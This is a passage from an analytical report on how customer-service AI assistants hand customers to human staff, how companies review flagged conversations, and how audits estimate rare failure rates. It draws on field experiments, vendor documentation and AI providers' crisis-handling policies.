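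The gap of 0.928 therefore combines any harm from the assistant, any benefit from the worker, and the monitor's selection of unhappy customers, so it does not isolate the effect of escalating. Matching customers on their first message cannot separate these. Customers in the emotional group started out calm, averaging 1.73 for negative emotion on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extreme), while those in the technical group started at 1.84.

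For the chats without an escalation, selection should mostly raise ratings, because these customers had stayed within the assistant's abilities and shown no obvious frustration. Yet they gave ratings 0.858 points lower than their matches did. The group includes any customers who left before an alert, but this result is still better evidence than the similar gap for emotional escalations that the assistant disappointed customers.

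Customers rated only 17% of all chats, which adds to the uncertainty, though the rate was similar in the two groups of workers. They rated 23% of the emotional escalations and their matches combined. If they rated the matches at the usual 17%, they rated about 30% of the emotional escalations. Angry customers may have been more likely to leave a rating, which would make the whole group look unhappier than it was. Repeat contact avoids this problem because the platform records it for every chat.

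Takeovers that workers started themselves came sooner and went better, which seems to support earlier handoffs. But workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked the ones they could fix. The company's records also do not show whether the problems were technical or emotional. The researchers think, from reading the chats, that there were both, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of problem.

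The comparison is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Ratings for worker-started takeovers and emotional escalations differ by about 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error if the two estimates are independent. The difference of about nine points in repeat contact is too large to attribute to sampling error, but it could come from which chats the workers chose to take over.

The experiment also had no group of customers who stayed with the assistant after an alert. It compared a handoff with having a person from the start, so it measures how much worse outcomes are when the assistant goes first. The threshold rule instead depends on r, the share of the loss that a person can still prevent once the assistant has begun. Emotional escalations could have done much worse than human service from the start and still have been much better than no escalation.

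The timing argument may still be right. It fits the theoretical point that a person can prevent less harm as a conversation goes on, and it would be surprising if seven unsuccessful rounds did no damage. But the customers' first messages were calm, which makes it difficult to act earlier. A monitor that fires before customers become frustrated has less evidence to go on, so it will send more people to staff unnecessarily. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit of acting sooner would outweigh the harm from those false alarms.

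### What happens after an earlier failure

Two other field studies help show how an earlier failure affects later service. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in the web appendices to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, describe the first, an experiment at a meal delivery company in which AI suggested replies that human staff could use. The company gave individual staff access at different times during 2021, and the researchers analysed 256,934 conversations. Staff characteristics such as experience and speed did not predict who received the tool first, which supports the claim that the timing was random.

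According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the experiment involved 138 staff, who replied 22% faster with the tool. Customers' sentiment by the end of the chat improved by 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, according to the appendices. Estimating the effect separately for each batch of staff gave smaller gains, of about 16% in speed and 0.28 points in sentiment.

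The sentiment score came from the customer's last message, which was often just "Thank you", so it may reflect politeness as much as satisfaction. A few customers left without replying, and for them the researchers used earlier messages, according to the appendices.

At the meal company, the tool improved sentiment more when the customer's first message was more negative, even after Zhang and Narayandas removed conversations that had started too positively to improve much. At Taobao, frustrated customers had the worst results. These findings do not conflict, because customers at the meal company were unhappy when they reached a person, whereas many at Taobao became unhappy while talking to the assistant. They suggest that a bad mood alone does not make a customer impossible to win back, although differences between the companies, tools and measures may also explain the contrast.

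Some of the meal company's customers benefited more than others. The institute reports that sentiment "barely improved" when customers repeated an earlier complaint. But the estimated gain in the appendices was about 0.26 points for repeat complaints, compared with 0.41 for requests to cancel a subscription and 0.32 for miscellaneous requests. The difference between repeat complaints and miscellaneous requests was not statistically significant.

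However, the researchers sensibly explain the smaller gain by noting that many repeat complaints had causes that staff could not remove. One customer kept receiving the wrong meals after the company opened a new distribution centre. The AI tool identified the cause and the agent offered credit, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". In the threshold rule, r is low when the person who takes over cannot fix the problem.

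Many of the meal company's customers had also used a chatbot before reaching staff. If the chatbot had failed to understand them, staff were 1.8 percentage points less likely to copy the AI's suggestions word for word. Staff may have trusted the AI less after seeing the chatbot fail, or they may have thought the customer would not welcome another automated reply. The data could not separate these explanations.

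The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that very fast replies from staff after a chatbot failure made customers think they were still talking to a machine, and that slower replies improved their mood. Deliberately delaying replies seems a poor solution for a customer in distress. Introducing the member of staff by name, with a first message that refers to something the customer has said, might remove the suspicion without making anyone wait.

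The second study, *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), also used difference-in-differences. It examined a large telecommunications company that replaced its automated phone menu with AI that callers could speak to. At first, callers spent longer with the AI and asked for a person more often, but both increases were temporary. Complaints fell and stayed lower.

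This result looks better than Taobao's partly because the AI replaced an automated phone menu, which few people like, while Taobao's assistant replaced a person. Complaints fell more among customers who had used the old menu a lot. A company that wants to know whether AI will reduce harm should therefore compare it with the service its customers would otherwise get. A flawed assistant may still be better than a two-hour queue or no service at night.

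Callers also had to learn to use the new system. For simple requests, complaints fell among both new and experienced users, but for complex requests the benefit came as customers gained experience with the AI. Taobao's experiment lasted only 17 days, so it may have missed a similar adjustment. But few people report a fraud or a death in the family often enough to become good at it, and they should not have to learn a new system during a crisis.

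Callers asked for a person more often and complained more when the voice system failed to recognise what they said. Wang, Huang and colleagues did not cause these failures at random, and callers with unusual problems may have been both harder to understand and more likely to complain. Still, the finding is consistent with the other two studies in suggesting that a failed machine can make the next stage of service harder. It also supports treating a failure to understand as a trigger in its own right, because the failure happens before the customer has had time to become very angry.

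All three studies used older technology. A current assistant would probably understand more callers and need fewer technical handoffs than Taobao's did in 2024. It could still leave a customer without a refund if only human staff could issue one.

### Specialised or mixed supervisors

Taobao's supervisors watched the assistant while also handling their own chats. Wang and colleagues consider a specialised team that would only supervise. Such a team might notice customers' frustration sooner and step in more willingly. But dealing with one annoyed customer after another could exhaust its members, and they might lose the skills that come from handling ordinary problems from start to finish.

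The mixed role helped with AI-ineligible chats. Treated workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six fewer seconds away from each one, out of an average of 213 seconds. The extra attention probably led to the higher ratings for these chats, though the quality bonus gave workers a reason to focus on them.

The value of this benefit depends on the share of chats that the assistant handles. If both effects on ratings stayed the same, the fall of 0.412 points would cancel out the rise of 0.091 once about 18% of chats were AI-eligible. This is only a rough guide, because the effects would surely change as the assistant took on harder problems. An average also doesn't show which customers are worse off, and slightly better service for many shoppers doesn't compensate someone whose refund has gone missing.

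Evidence on how AI affects staff also gives some reason for caution about mixed work. Zhang and Narayandas (2025) found in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that AI improved the mood of staff at a meal delivery company who worked only on chats, but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. These staff were mixing channels rather than supervising an assistant, so the result may not apply to supervisors. But it suggests that a company should ask its supervisors how they are coping, as well as count the chats they complete.

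No group in the Taobao experiment worked only as supervisors, so the choice between the two designs is still a matter of judgement. A compromise seems reasonable for a bank. Ordinary staff could supervise the assistant alongside their own chats and deal with fees and technical problems, while a separate team took conversations in which the customer might be in danger. The bank would keep the benefit of mixed roles for most chats without relying on a worker with three chats open to recognise a crisis.

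### The experiment nobody has published

No published field experiment appears to have randomised the threshold of a distress trigger or when it hands a customer to staff. Taobao's sentiment monitor dealt with frustration, and every treated worker used the same version. Zhang and Narayandas randomised when staff received a tool, not when customers received help.

A company could test the timing argument with a small change to a monitor like Taobao's. If the monitor scores each chat and hands it over at a high threshold, the company could add a lower one. When a chat first crossed the lower threshold, the system would randomly either hand it over immediately or wait for the usual alert. Customers in the two groups would be equally frustrated at that point, so any later difference would come from the earlier handoff.

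An experiment on ordinary frustration would not take long. If 43% of customers normally contacted the company again, researchers would need about 2,100 chats to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points. The 302 treated workers at Taobao received 972 emotional alerts in 17 days, including chats the researchers later discarded as unmatched. At that rate, they would have reached 2,100 in about five weeks, or sooner with a lower alert threshold.

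The researchers would need to measure outcomes as well as ratings. For a bank, these would include whether customers recovered their money, left before a worker arrived, or came back with the same problem. The researchers would also need to check whether extra handoffs slowed service for everyone else. If the same workers served both groups, a surge of early handoffs could delay customers in the other group and make early handoffs look better than they were. Randomising whole teams or shifts would reduce this problem but would require more chats.

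A test for customers in danger would need more care, because a company should not delay help that it would normally give. It could keep offering help to everyone who meets its existing threshold, and randomise offers only among customers just below it. Some distressed people would still get no offer, so the company would need independent ethical review and a rule for stopping early. But customers just below the threshold already go without help, and nobody will know whether the threshold is in the right place unless someone runs such a test.

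## How companies carry out handoffs and review conversations

Most public detail about how businesses run handoffs comes from the companies that sell the software. Their setup guides describe the available settings but seldom include data on how many businesses use them or whether customers benefit. The guides are still useful for understanding risk, because the settings and defaults show where a handoff can fail.

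### From trigger to transfer

Suppose Ruth's bank runs its chat on one of these products. When a trigger fires, the assistant can either transfer her at once or ask whether she wants a person. Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules* describes both. Fin transfers customers immediately if they clearly ask for a person or if one of the business's own rules requires it. It offers a transfer instead if the customer is upset, types a bare word such as "agent", or repeats the same thing across three turns. If something triggers a second offer straight after the first, Fin transfers the customer without asking again.

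Offering a handoff suits customers who chose a chatbot to avoid people. However, Intercom's chatbot, Fin, may try to solve an angry customer's problem before making the offer, because Intercom believes that escalating too early makes Fin less effective. This kind of delay may explain what went wrong in the emotional escalations at Taobao.

Intercom's advice about upset customers is also inconsistent. One of its sample instructions tells Fin to escalate immediately when a customer uses words such as "ridiculous". Later in the same guide, Intercom tells businesses to avoid instructions like "escalate if the customer is upset" unless a transfer is always the right outcome, because most customers accept an offer of a person even when Fin could have solved the problem. Intercom treats this as a waste of staff time, but it could also mean that many customers wanted a person and had not asked. Intercom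 also has a financial interest in limiting transfers, since it bills businesses for conversations that Fin resolves but not for those it escalates. Salesforce, a rival, promotes its own voice assistant as a better "gatekeeper" that reduces transfers.

When Fin transfers a customer, it normally tells them that it is connecting them with a member of staff. If the bank had disabled that message, Ruth would get no reply until a person joined, even though she had said she was not coping. Another setting has Fin ask for more information before the handover. This saves staff time when a customer reports a missing parcel, but it is a poor response to someone in distress, so a bank should probably leave such questions until a person has joined.

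The next step is to choose a team. In Intercom's product, escalation rules determine when to transfer a customer, and a separate workflow determines where. The guide's sample workflow suggests an online community to customers on the free plan and sends everyone else to a support team. To send Ruth to specialists, a bank would need to build a similar branch. Some products do not allow this. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules* states that all of a business's rules lead to the same destination, whatever the topic. Customers in distress would then join the same queue as customers asking about a delivery, and staff would have to sort them again by hand.

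Default settings can also leave gaps that a business may not notice. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, a new assistant answers a request for a person with a simple message and doesn't transfer anyone until the business adds a transfer step. Assistants created inside Microsoft's customer-service product already have that step. Intercom's escalation rules now apply to phone calls as well as written messages, but rules that a business wrote before 20 October 2026 cover only chat and email until someone adds the phone channel. A bank with an older rule for vulnerable customers could easily assume that the rule covers callers too.

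A member of staff then has to accept the chat. In Microsoft's design, that person sees an alert, reads the history and continues the conversation. But Microsoft's reports list a session as escalated once it reaches the transfer step, even if nobody has replied. The mismatch between the record and what happened can be greater when a business uses Fin without Intercom's own help desk. According to Intercom's developer documentation, Fin then closes its conversation and leaves the business's own system to find a person. If that system fails, nobody replies to Ruth, but Fin's record still shows her chat as escalated and complete.

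### When nobody is free

Ruth writes late in the evening, when many teams have gone home. Zendesk lets a business check whether staff are available before attempting a transfer, and email the support team if they are not. The business can also choose what the assistant does if a transfer fails. Microsoft offers similar options for busy periods, such as starting an action when the average wait for incoming calls passes a set limit.

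These fallbacks work well for a refund, which can wait until morning, but poorly for a customer who says they are not coping. A business that sets one fallback for every trigger will treat both the same way. The bank could give Ruth the details of a crisis line that is open at night and tell her when a specialist will call. If Fin has no staff to transfer to, it does not offer a person. This avoids a false promise, but customers who write at night may never learn that they could have spoken to someone.

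Zendesk's advice for businesses with few staff is more worrying. It describes a team of four who work from nine to five and handle 200 to 250 conversations a day, or one every eight to ten minutes each. Zendesk recommends that such a team keep live transfers for issues like product questions and shipping failures, which can affect revenue or satisfaction scores. The same guide also tells businesses to consider urgency and lists sensitive queries among those that may need a person, but in this example Zendesk ranks conversations by what the business could lose. Ruth's $35 fee would rank near the bottom, although it may matter a great deal to her.

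Instead of escalating, a company can have staff check the assistant's replies while it continues the conversation. With Intercom's "Ask for input" feature, Fin drafts an answer, a member of staff approves or corrects it, and Fin sends the result. This could have stopped the false statement that the bank does not refund such fees. But the feature normally applies only when Fin's confidence is below a set level, and Ruth's assistant was confidently wrong. The bank would therefore have to choose the highest setting, at which Fin always asks for input.

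The business must also decide what happens if staff don't respond. Fin can wait indefinitely, pass the chat to a person, or send its unapproved draft after a set time. Intercom's example settings show Fin sending the draft after 24 hours. For a question about a bank's terms, that setting would remove the protection of staff approval when staff are busiest.

The guides cover follow-up least. Intercom leaves it to the workflow each business builds. Zendesk asks businesses to look for open email tickets that its assistant has stopped answering, because these may need a person. This task has probably become harder. Until December 2025, Zendesk's email assistants stopped after completing one request (Zendesk, 2025). Businesses can now let them continue indefinitely, but must then add a handoff at the right points in every dialogue, because reaching an empty message does not start one.

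### What the member of staff sees

Microsoft's product can pass on the full conversation, the topics the customer raised, their latest message and a private note to the staff member. It also passes on any details the assistant collected, such as a branch or an order number. If two topics stored a detail under the same name, only the more recent value is kept. So if the assistant recorded the $35 fee and then a second amount under the same name, staff would see only the second unless they read the transcript.

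Staff with three chats open may not read the transcript, so many products add a summary. An accurate summary can still leave out the most important point. "Customer asked for a refund of a $35 fee and was told it is non-refundable" is a fair account of Ruth's chat, but it omits her remark about not coping and repeats the assistant's mistake without marking it as one. A better summary would separate what the customer asked for, what the assistant promised or refused, and any sign of distress in the customer's own words.

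According to Intercom's *AI Issue Summary vs. AI Conversation Summary*, a conversation needs at least four visible messages to get an automatic summary, and a business can have at most 1,500 of these summaries an hour. If Ruth's bank transferred her straight after her remark about not coping, the chat would contain three messages, or perhaps four with the transfer announcement, so it might not get a summary. Staff can read so short a chat in seconds. The hourly limit matters more, because a large bank would be most likely to reach it during an outage, when many worried customers arrive together and staff have the least time to read. Staff can still request a summary manually.

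None of this shows that the staff member has understood the problem. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) examined documents from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce and found that the documents described passing on context but not checking whether the recipient understood it. They propose testing a handover by asking recipients to explain the situation and say what remains unresolved. They developed the idea for complex projects, illustrated it only with hypothetical cases, and warn that repeating something back does not prove full understanding.

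A light version of this check would suit customer service. The member of staff could begin with "You'd like the $35 fee back, and you said you can't cope any more. Have I got that right?" Ruth can correct this in a few words, and she can see that someone has read what she wrote. The check takes perhaps half a minute. A business could measure how often customers had to correct it.

### How a review system works

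Output monitoring begins with a log of the messages. The log also has to record the model version, its instructions, and the documents it drew on, so that the bank can find out why the assistant gave a false answer. If the log shows which triggers fired and when a person first replied, the bank can also check its handoffs.

The bank should then redact the transcript before others read it, replacing names, account numbers and similar details with neutral labels. A few authorised people must be able to reverse the redaction, or nobody can contact Ruth when a reviewer finds the mistake. Redaction also cannot make a chat anonymous if the customer has described her illness or family in her own words.

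Software then scores the conversations. Tyrangiel's *Monitors explained* describes a system that Intercom sells for this. A monitor selects conversations for review, and a scorecard lists the questions to ask about each one. A language model, a person or both can answer the questions. Monitors can take a random sample or look for particular risks. The ready-made ones include monitors for financially vulnerable customers, mishandled escalations and conversations that repeat without making progress.

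Businesses need both targeted and random selection. Reviewers find more problems per hour with targeted selection, but only the kinds that someone thought to look for. A random sample shows how common problems are and can reveal new ones, though a small sample will miss the rarest. Google Cloud promotes its product as a replacement for random sampling because software can score every conversation, while manual review often covers less than 1%. The wider coverage is an improvement, but the judges tested by Bentley and colleagues missed about one in five of the worst responses, and scoring every conversation would repeat that error across all of them. People still need to read a random sample to learn what the software misses.

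Intercom's auto-review setting raises the same problem because it marks a conversation as passed if it meets every criterion the model scores, without requiring anyone to read it. Staff see only the failures and the conversations the model could not score with confidence.

Perrott explains in *How to create a Monitor* that a monitor includes a conversation only if it has at least two messages from the customer and two from Fin. Ruth's chat qualifies, but no monitor would have included it if she had left after the first false answer. Intercom does not yet offer scoring against a business's own policies, so the model might well pass a polite, clear but false statement about refunds. If Ruth reopened the chat the next day to complain, its score would not change. Monitors review conversations only after Fin has finished or the chat has closed, and Intercom has not yet released real-time alerts,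 so the system cannot start a handoff.

When a reviewer confirms a failure, the bank has to decide how serious it is. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, offer a starting point. They searched a public database of AI incidents, kept the 52 in which a chatbot's output had caused or could cause harm, and sorted the problems into ten categories. These include false information, bad advice, leaks of confidential data and commitments the business did not intend to make. Ruth's case belongs under false information, because what she was told about a policy was wrong.

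However, false information can lead one customer to lose $35 and another to lose a home, so a category does not measure severity. A useful grade would also reflect how much the customer lost, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many others heard the same thing. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about returned payments, the total loss could be much larger than the small loss in Ruth's case. The grade should determine who must act and by when. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and they recommend making a named senior person responsible.

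Stanley and Lettie divide a chatbot's work into six stages, from processing the customer's message to presenting the reply, and list safeguards for each. To correct the assistant, the bank could use an approved answer whenever the assistant recognises a question about fees, or check each draft against its terms before sending it. Neither change would help Ruth, whose 60 days are running out, so the bank should also search its logs for everyone who received the false answer and write to them.

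Finally, the bank should retest the system after any change to the model, the assistant's instructions or the policies behind its answers. The simplest way is to keep a file of past failures and run the new version on them, along with ordinary chats to check that it does not raise new false alarms. The monitor needs retesting too. If the bank extends its time limit for disputes from 60 to 90 days but leaves the old figure in the scoring instructions, the monitor may mark correct answers as wrong. Perrott describes a tool that lets staff try out a monitor on recent conversations and mark each of its decisions as right or wrong. This is a good way to improve the wording of the monitor's instructions, but a few recent chats will rarely include anyone at risk of suicide.

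### Outside vendors and private conversations

Many businesses send their transcripts to another company for storage or scoring, and customers have sued over this, calling it eavesdropping. Several cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law that prohibits listening in on a call without the consent of everyone on it. People who win can receive at least $5,000 for each violation, so a claim on behalf of many customers can become very large.

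In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to Verizon, Hulu and other companies complained that Google's contact centre software had listened to their calls with staff, transcribed them and suggested replies. Google argued that it only supplied the companies with a tool. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to continue because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. Some other judges have treated a vendor as an extension of the business unless it used the data for itself. This early ruling does not mean the callers will win, but it makes monitoring by outside vendors riskier.

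A business can reduce the risk by telling customers at the start who will process the conversation, and by choosing a vendor that is technically unable to use it for anything else. It could also run a smaller judge model on its own computers, like the one Keeman and Keeman trained. Telling customers may lead some to disclose less, an effect that Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment did not test. But that is a weak reason not to tell them, because those customers would then be confiding in an assistant while mistaken about who was listening.

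### Measures that reward harm

Intercom suggests that businesses track how many conversations Fin escalates, the escalation rate and the reasons for each handoff. These measures are useful, but none shows whether a person replied in time. Several common measures, including the deflection rate, can improve even when customers are worse off.

| Measure | How it can improve while customers lose |
|---|---|
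| Lower escalation rate | The assistant delays or never makes the offer of a person |
| Shorter conversations | Customers give up sooner, or staff rush them |
| Faster first response | The assistant gives a wrong answer at once |
| More chats that pass automatic review | The business loosens the criteria or changes to a more lenient judge |
| Higher average rating | Unhappy customers leave without giving one |
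| More chats marked as escalated | The system counts transfers that nobody accepts |

The last row shows that a higher escalation target would not solve the problem, because a business could meet it by sending everyone to a queue that no one answers. It would be better to report each of these figures with a second one that would get worse if the business gamed the first in this way. For example, a bank could report the escalation rate with the share of customers who left without a solution, and the number of transfers with the time until a person replied. For fees, it could also report how much money wrongly charged customers got back.

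### How large assistant providers handle flagged conversations

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT receive far more disclosures of suicidal thoughts and violent plans than a bank's chatbot does, and their providers have published more about how they handle these disclosures. The assistants do not offer escalation to a staff member who joins the chat.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles dangerous content. Classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and other tools flag conversations or accounts. Trained staff then examine each flag in context, including what the user wrote before and after it. They can dismiss the case, ban the user, or pass it on for a deeper investigation against set criteria. Users can appeal a ban. If the company concludes that other people face an imminent and credible risk of harm, it notifies the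 police.

OpenAI treats a risk of suicide differently.

| Situation | What the user sees | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| An adult who may be suicidal | Crisis lines and encouragement to seek help | A contact the user chose in advance, after human review |
| A teenager in acute distress, with a linked parent account | Crisis lines and encouragement to seek help | The parent, after human review |
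| A credible, imminent threat to others | A refusal and possibly a ban | The police, after human review and a deeper investigation |

Parents do not get access to the teenager's conversations and learn only what they need to support the teenager's safety. The rules for a chosen contact are also strict about privacy. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, no reviewer sees a conversation under this scheme until the company has told the user that it may notify the contact. OpenAI's description of how it reviews possible violence includes no similar promise, presumably because a warning could lead a dangerous person to hide their plans.

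The scheme also leaves many people out. It is available only on personal accounts, so an employee who confides in ChatGPT through a company account has no trusted contact there. An adult who never chose a contact gets only a referral. When OpenAI launched the scheme in May 2026, it referred to self-harm in general. The current help page refers to suicide throughout, which may be only a change of wording or may mean the scheme now covers less. OpenAI says the scheme is not an emergency service and the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

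OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for treating suicide differently. Osano, which sells privacy software, quotes an earlier OpenAI rule that the company would not refer people at risk of self-harm to the police, given the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. The April 2026 account still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. The distinction is reasonable, because many of the reluctant Koko users did not want the police called, and people who expect a visit from officers may stop disclosing anything. Protecting someone else is also a stronger reason to override a user's wishes than protecting the user. But this policy leaves an adult in immediate danger dependent on their own willingness to phone for help.

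Police can sometimes obtain user data by requesting it from a company. OpenAI's policy for government agencies (2026) allows it to release user data on request if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. As written, this covers danger to any person, which would include the user.

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for judging a threat credible and imminent, which is a difficult decision. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, explained the change in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account months earlier but had not reported it to the police. Reviewers no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same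 account if it found it now. She also disclosed that the perpetrator had used a second account, which shows that a ban can move a dangerous user out of the company's view without leading anyone to intervene.

Looser criteria should catch more real threats, but they will also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than two a day, but gave no breakdown. Without knowing how many flags reviewers dismissed or what the police found, the public cannot tell how many referrals involved such people or whether the threshold is in the right place. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that there was also no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI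 plans regular reports from early 2027, which would be much more useful if they included these details.

OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. This may stop ChatGPT from reinforcing the fixation, but it leaves the person with no one to talk to at that moment, so the company should find out where those users go next.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, relies mainly on referral. According to its help page on crisis support, a detection system separate from Claude can display a banner with helplines and a short digital safety plan for the user to complete. Anthropic also says, in an account of its safeguards, that Claude should direct people to professionals, friends or family. The company has also gone to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports within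 six weeks, one about a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, and criticises the lack of a published threshold for reporting. Users who cannot find out what leads to a report may avoid mentioning anything that sounds violent, including violence they have suffered.

A bank should not simply copy these arrangements, because it already knows who Ruth is and may employ staff who talk to vulnerable customers. OpenAI's scheme is designed for a company that has no such staff for its users, so messaging a friend is a sensible substitute. For Ruth, talking to a trained adviser would be a more direct response and keep her debts private from her family.

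### Staff who read the conversations

Human review protects users from automated mistakes, but it also lets strangers read some of their most private messages. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, describes people's anger when OpenAI disclosed that a small team could read conversations about harming others and involve the police. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and requires confidentiality, which reduces the risk of a leak, but users who thought nobody was reading may still feel betrayed.

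The work is also hard on the people who do it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. A worker called Sarah felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. This is journalism about one team, so it can't show how common such strain is. As the title suggests, people who review conversations afterward may also learn that someone was in danger only when it is too late to help.

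Better filters could increase the strain on reviewers. In the earlier example of two-stage screening, the second stage made real cases about ten times as common among the conversations that staff checked. At five minutes a check, a reviewer would go from seeing one conversation about suicide every two hours to more than five an hour. The service would need far fewer hours of this work, but each hour would be much harder. A company that plans only for the number of flags will miss this. Companies could limit the time anyone spends on such cases each day, rotate people through other work, and tell reviewers what happened after they passed a case on.

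When staff are overloaded, companies can raise the threshold for review, as the clinicians who audited Ash did. This protects staff and may be unavoidable, but it shifts the burden to users whose conversations are no longer reviewed. A company that does this should record it as a safety decision and estimate how many real cases it will miss.

### Firms that brought staff back

Two well-known firms have reversed part of their automation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. It reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and that customers were about as satisfied as with human staff.

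In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting remote staff so that customers could always reach a person. It also kept giving its chatbot more to do, and by November 2025 it estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

Klarna has not published figures showing what went wrong. Its early results could reflect good service, but also some customers giving up. The later admission is a good reason not to accept such results without knowing whether customers got what they needed, though it does not prove that customers gave up.

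Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the staff and let them choose whether to keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

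The bank and the union had opposite interests in the dispute, and neither published the full call records. Still, the bank's admission went against its own interest, so it is stronger evidence than an advertisement for the assistant would be. It shows that a large bank misjudged how many staff it still needed. Even if the assistant took 2,000 calls a week, the remaining staff could have become busier because demand rose or the calls that reached them took longer. A bank that automates easy questions should therefore wait to see how many difficult ones are left before deciding how many staff it can cut.

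## Audits of real conversations

Companies rarely report how often their assistants fail. An audit estimates this by having people read a sample of real conversations. Serious failures are rare, so even a large sample may contain none, and the auditor then has to work out how common they could still be.

### Estimating a rare failure

Suppose reviewers at Ruth's bank read 500 randomly chosen chats and find none in which the assistant mishandled a customer in danger. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random chats contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample one time in 20 is the solution of

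(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n conversations contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For 500 chats without a failure, the limit is 0.6%, so the bank could still be failing up to 60 customers in every 10,000. The bank would need 10,000 chats without a failure to lower the limit to three in 10,000, the rate at which the trigger in the earlier example missed cases. A single failure in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n.

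The rule assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every failure. Its result applies only to the period the chats came from, so a bank that changes its model has to audit a new sample.

The sample must also include unflagged conversations, because that is where the missed customers are. To find them faster, the bank can read more of the chats that scored just below the threshold and then weight the results. Suppose 400 of the 9,888 unflagged chats scored close to the threshold. Reviewers read all 112 flagged chats and find 12 cases, read 200 of the 400 and find one, and read 300 of the remaining 9,488 and find none. Each chat read in the middle group represents two, so the estimated total is 14. But each chat read in the last group represents about 32, so a single case there would have more than tripled the estimate. By the rule of three, that group could still contain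 up to 95 cases.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can score every conversation, but its count of failures includes false alarms and leaves out the failures it missed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

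The numerator subtracts the false alarms, and the denominator scales up what remains to allow for missed cases. In the earlier example, the trigger had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and it flagged 1.12% of chats. The formula gives 0.0012 ÷ 0.79, or 0.15%, which is the correct base rate.

When cases are rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With the same number of flags, the estimate would be about three cases in 10,000 instead of 15 if the true specificity were 98.9%, and 28 if it were 99.1%. At 98.8%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled chats from customers who were not at risk, far more than most banks could label. The correction works much better for common failures. If the same judge flagged 10% of chats for false statements about fees, the corrected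 rate would be 11.4%, and changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point would hardly affect it.

The bank also has to choose carefully which conversations it uses to measure the judge's error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the correction goes wrong if the judge makes more mistakes on high-risk material and the people checking it used examples chosen for convenience. The bank can avoid this by drawing the labelled examples with the same sampling method as the audit and giving them the same weights.

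A judge with low sensitivity can miss so many defects that the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, and estimated that the judges recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns. On one dataset, the judge flagged nothing. If such a judge did report defects in 10% of cases, the true rate might be between 29% and 56%. The paper offers this range only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity by type of defect and not by message. Even so, managers who see no alerts from a monitor cannot assume that the chatbot is working well.

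*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) confirms that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and describes an alternative that relies more on people. This method takes the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all chats and its flag rate on that sample. Suppose staff find false statements in 4% of 1,000 random chats, while the judge flags 5% of those chats and 6% of all chats. Adding half of the one-point difference gives an estimate of 4.5%. The method uses whichever fraction makes the estimate most precise, so a poor judge has little influence on it.

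### The Ash audit

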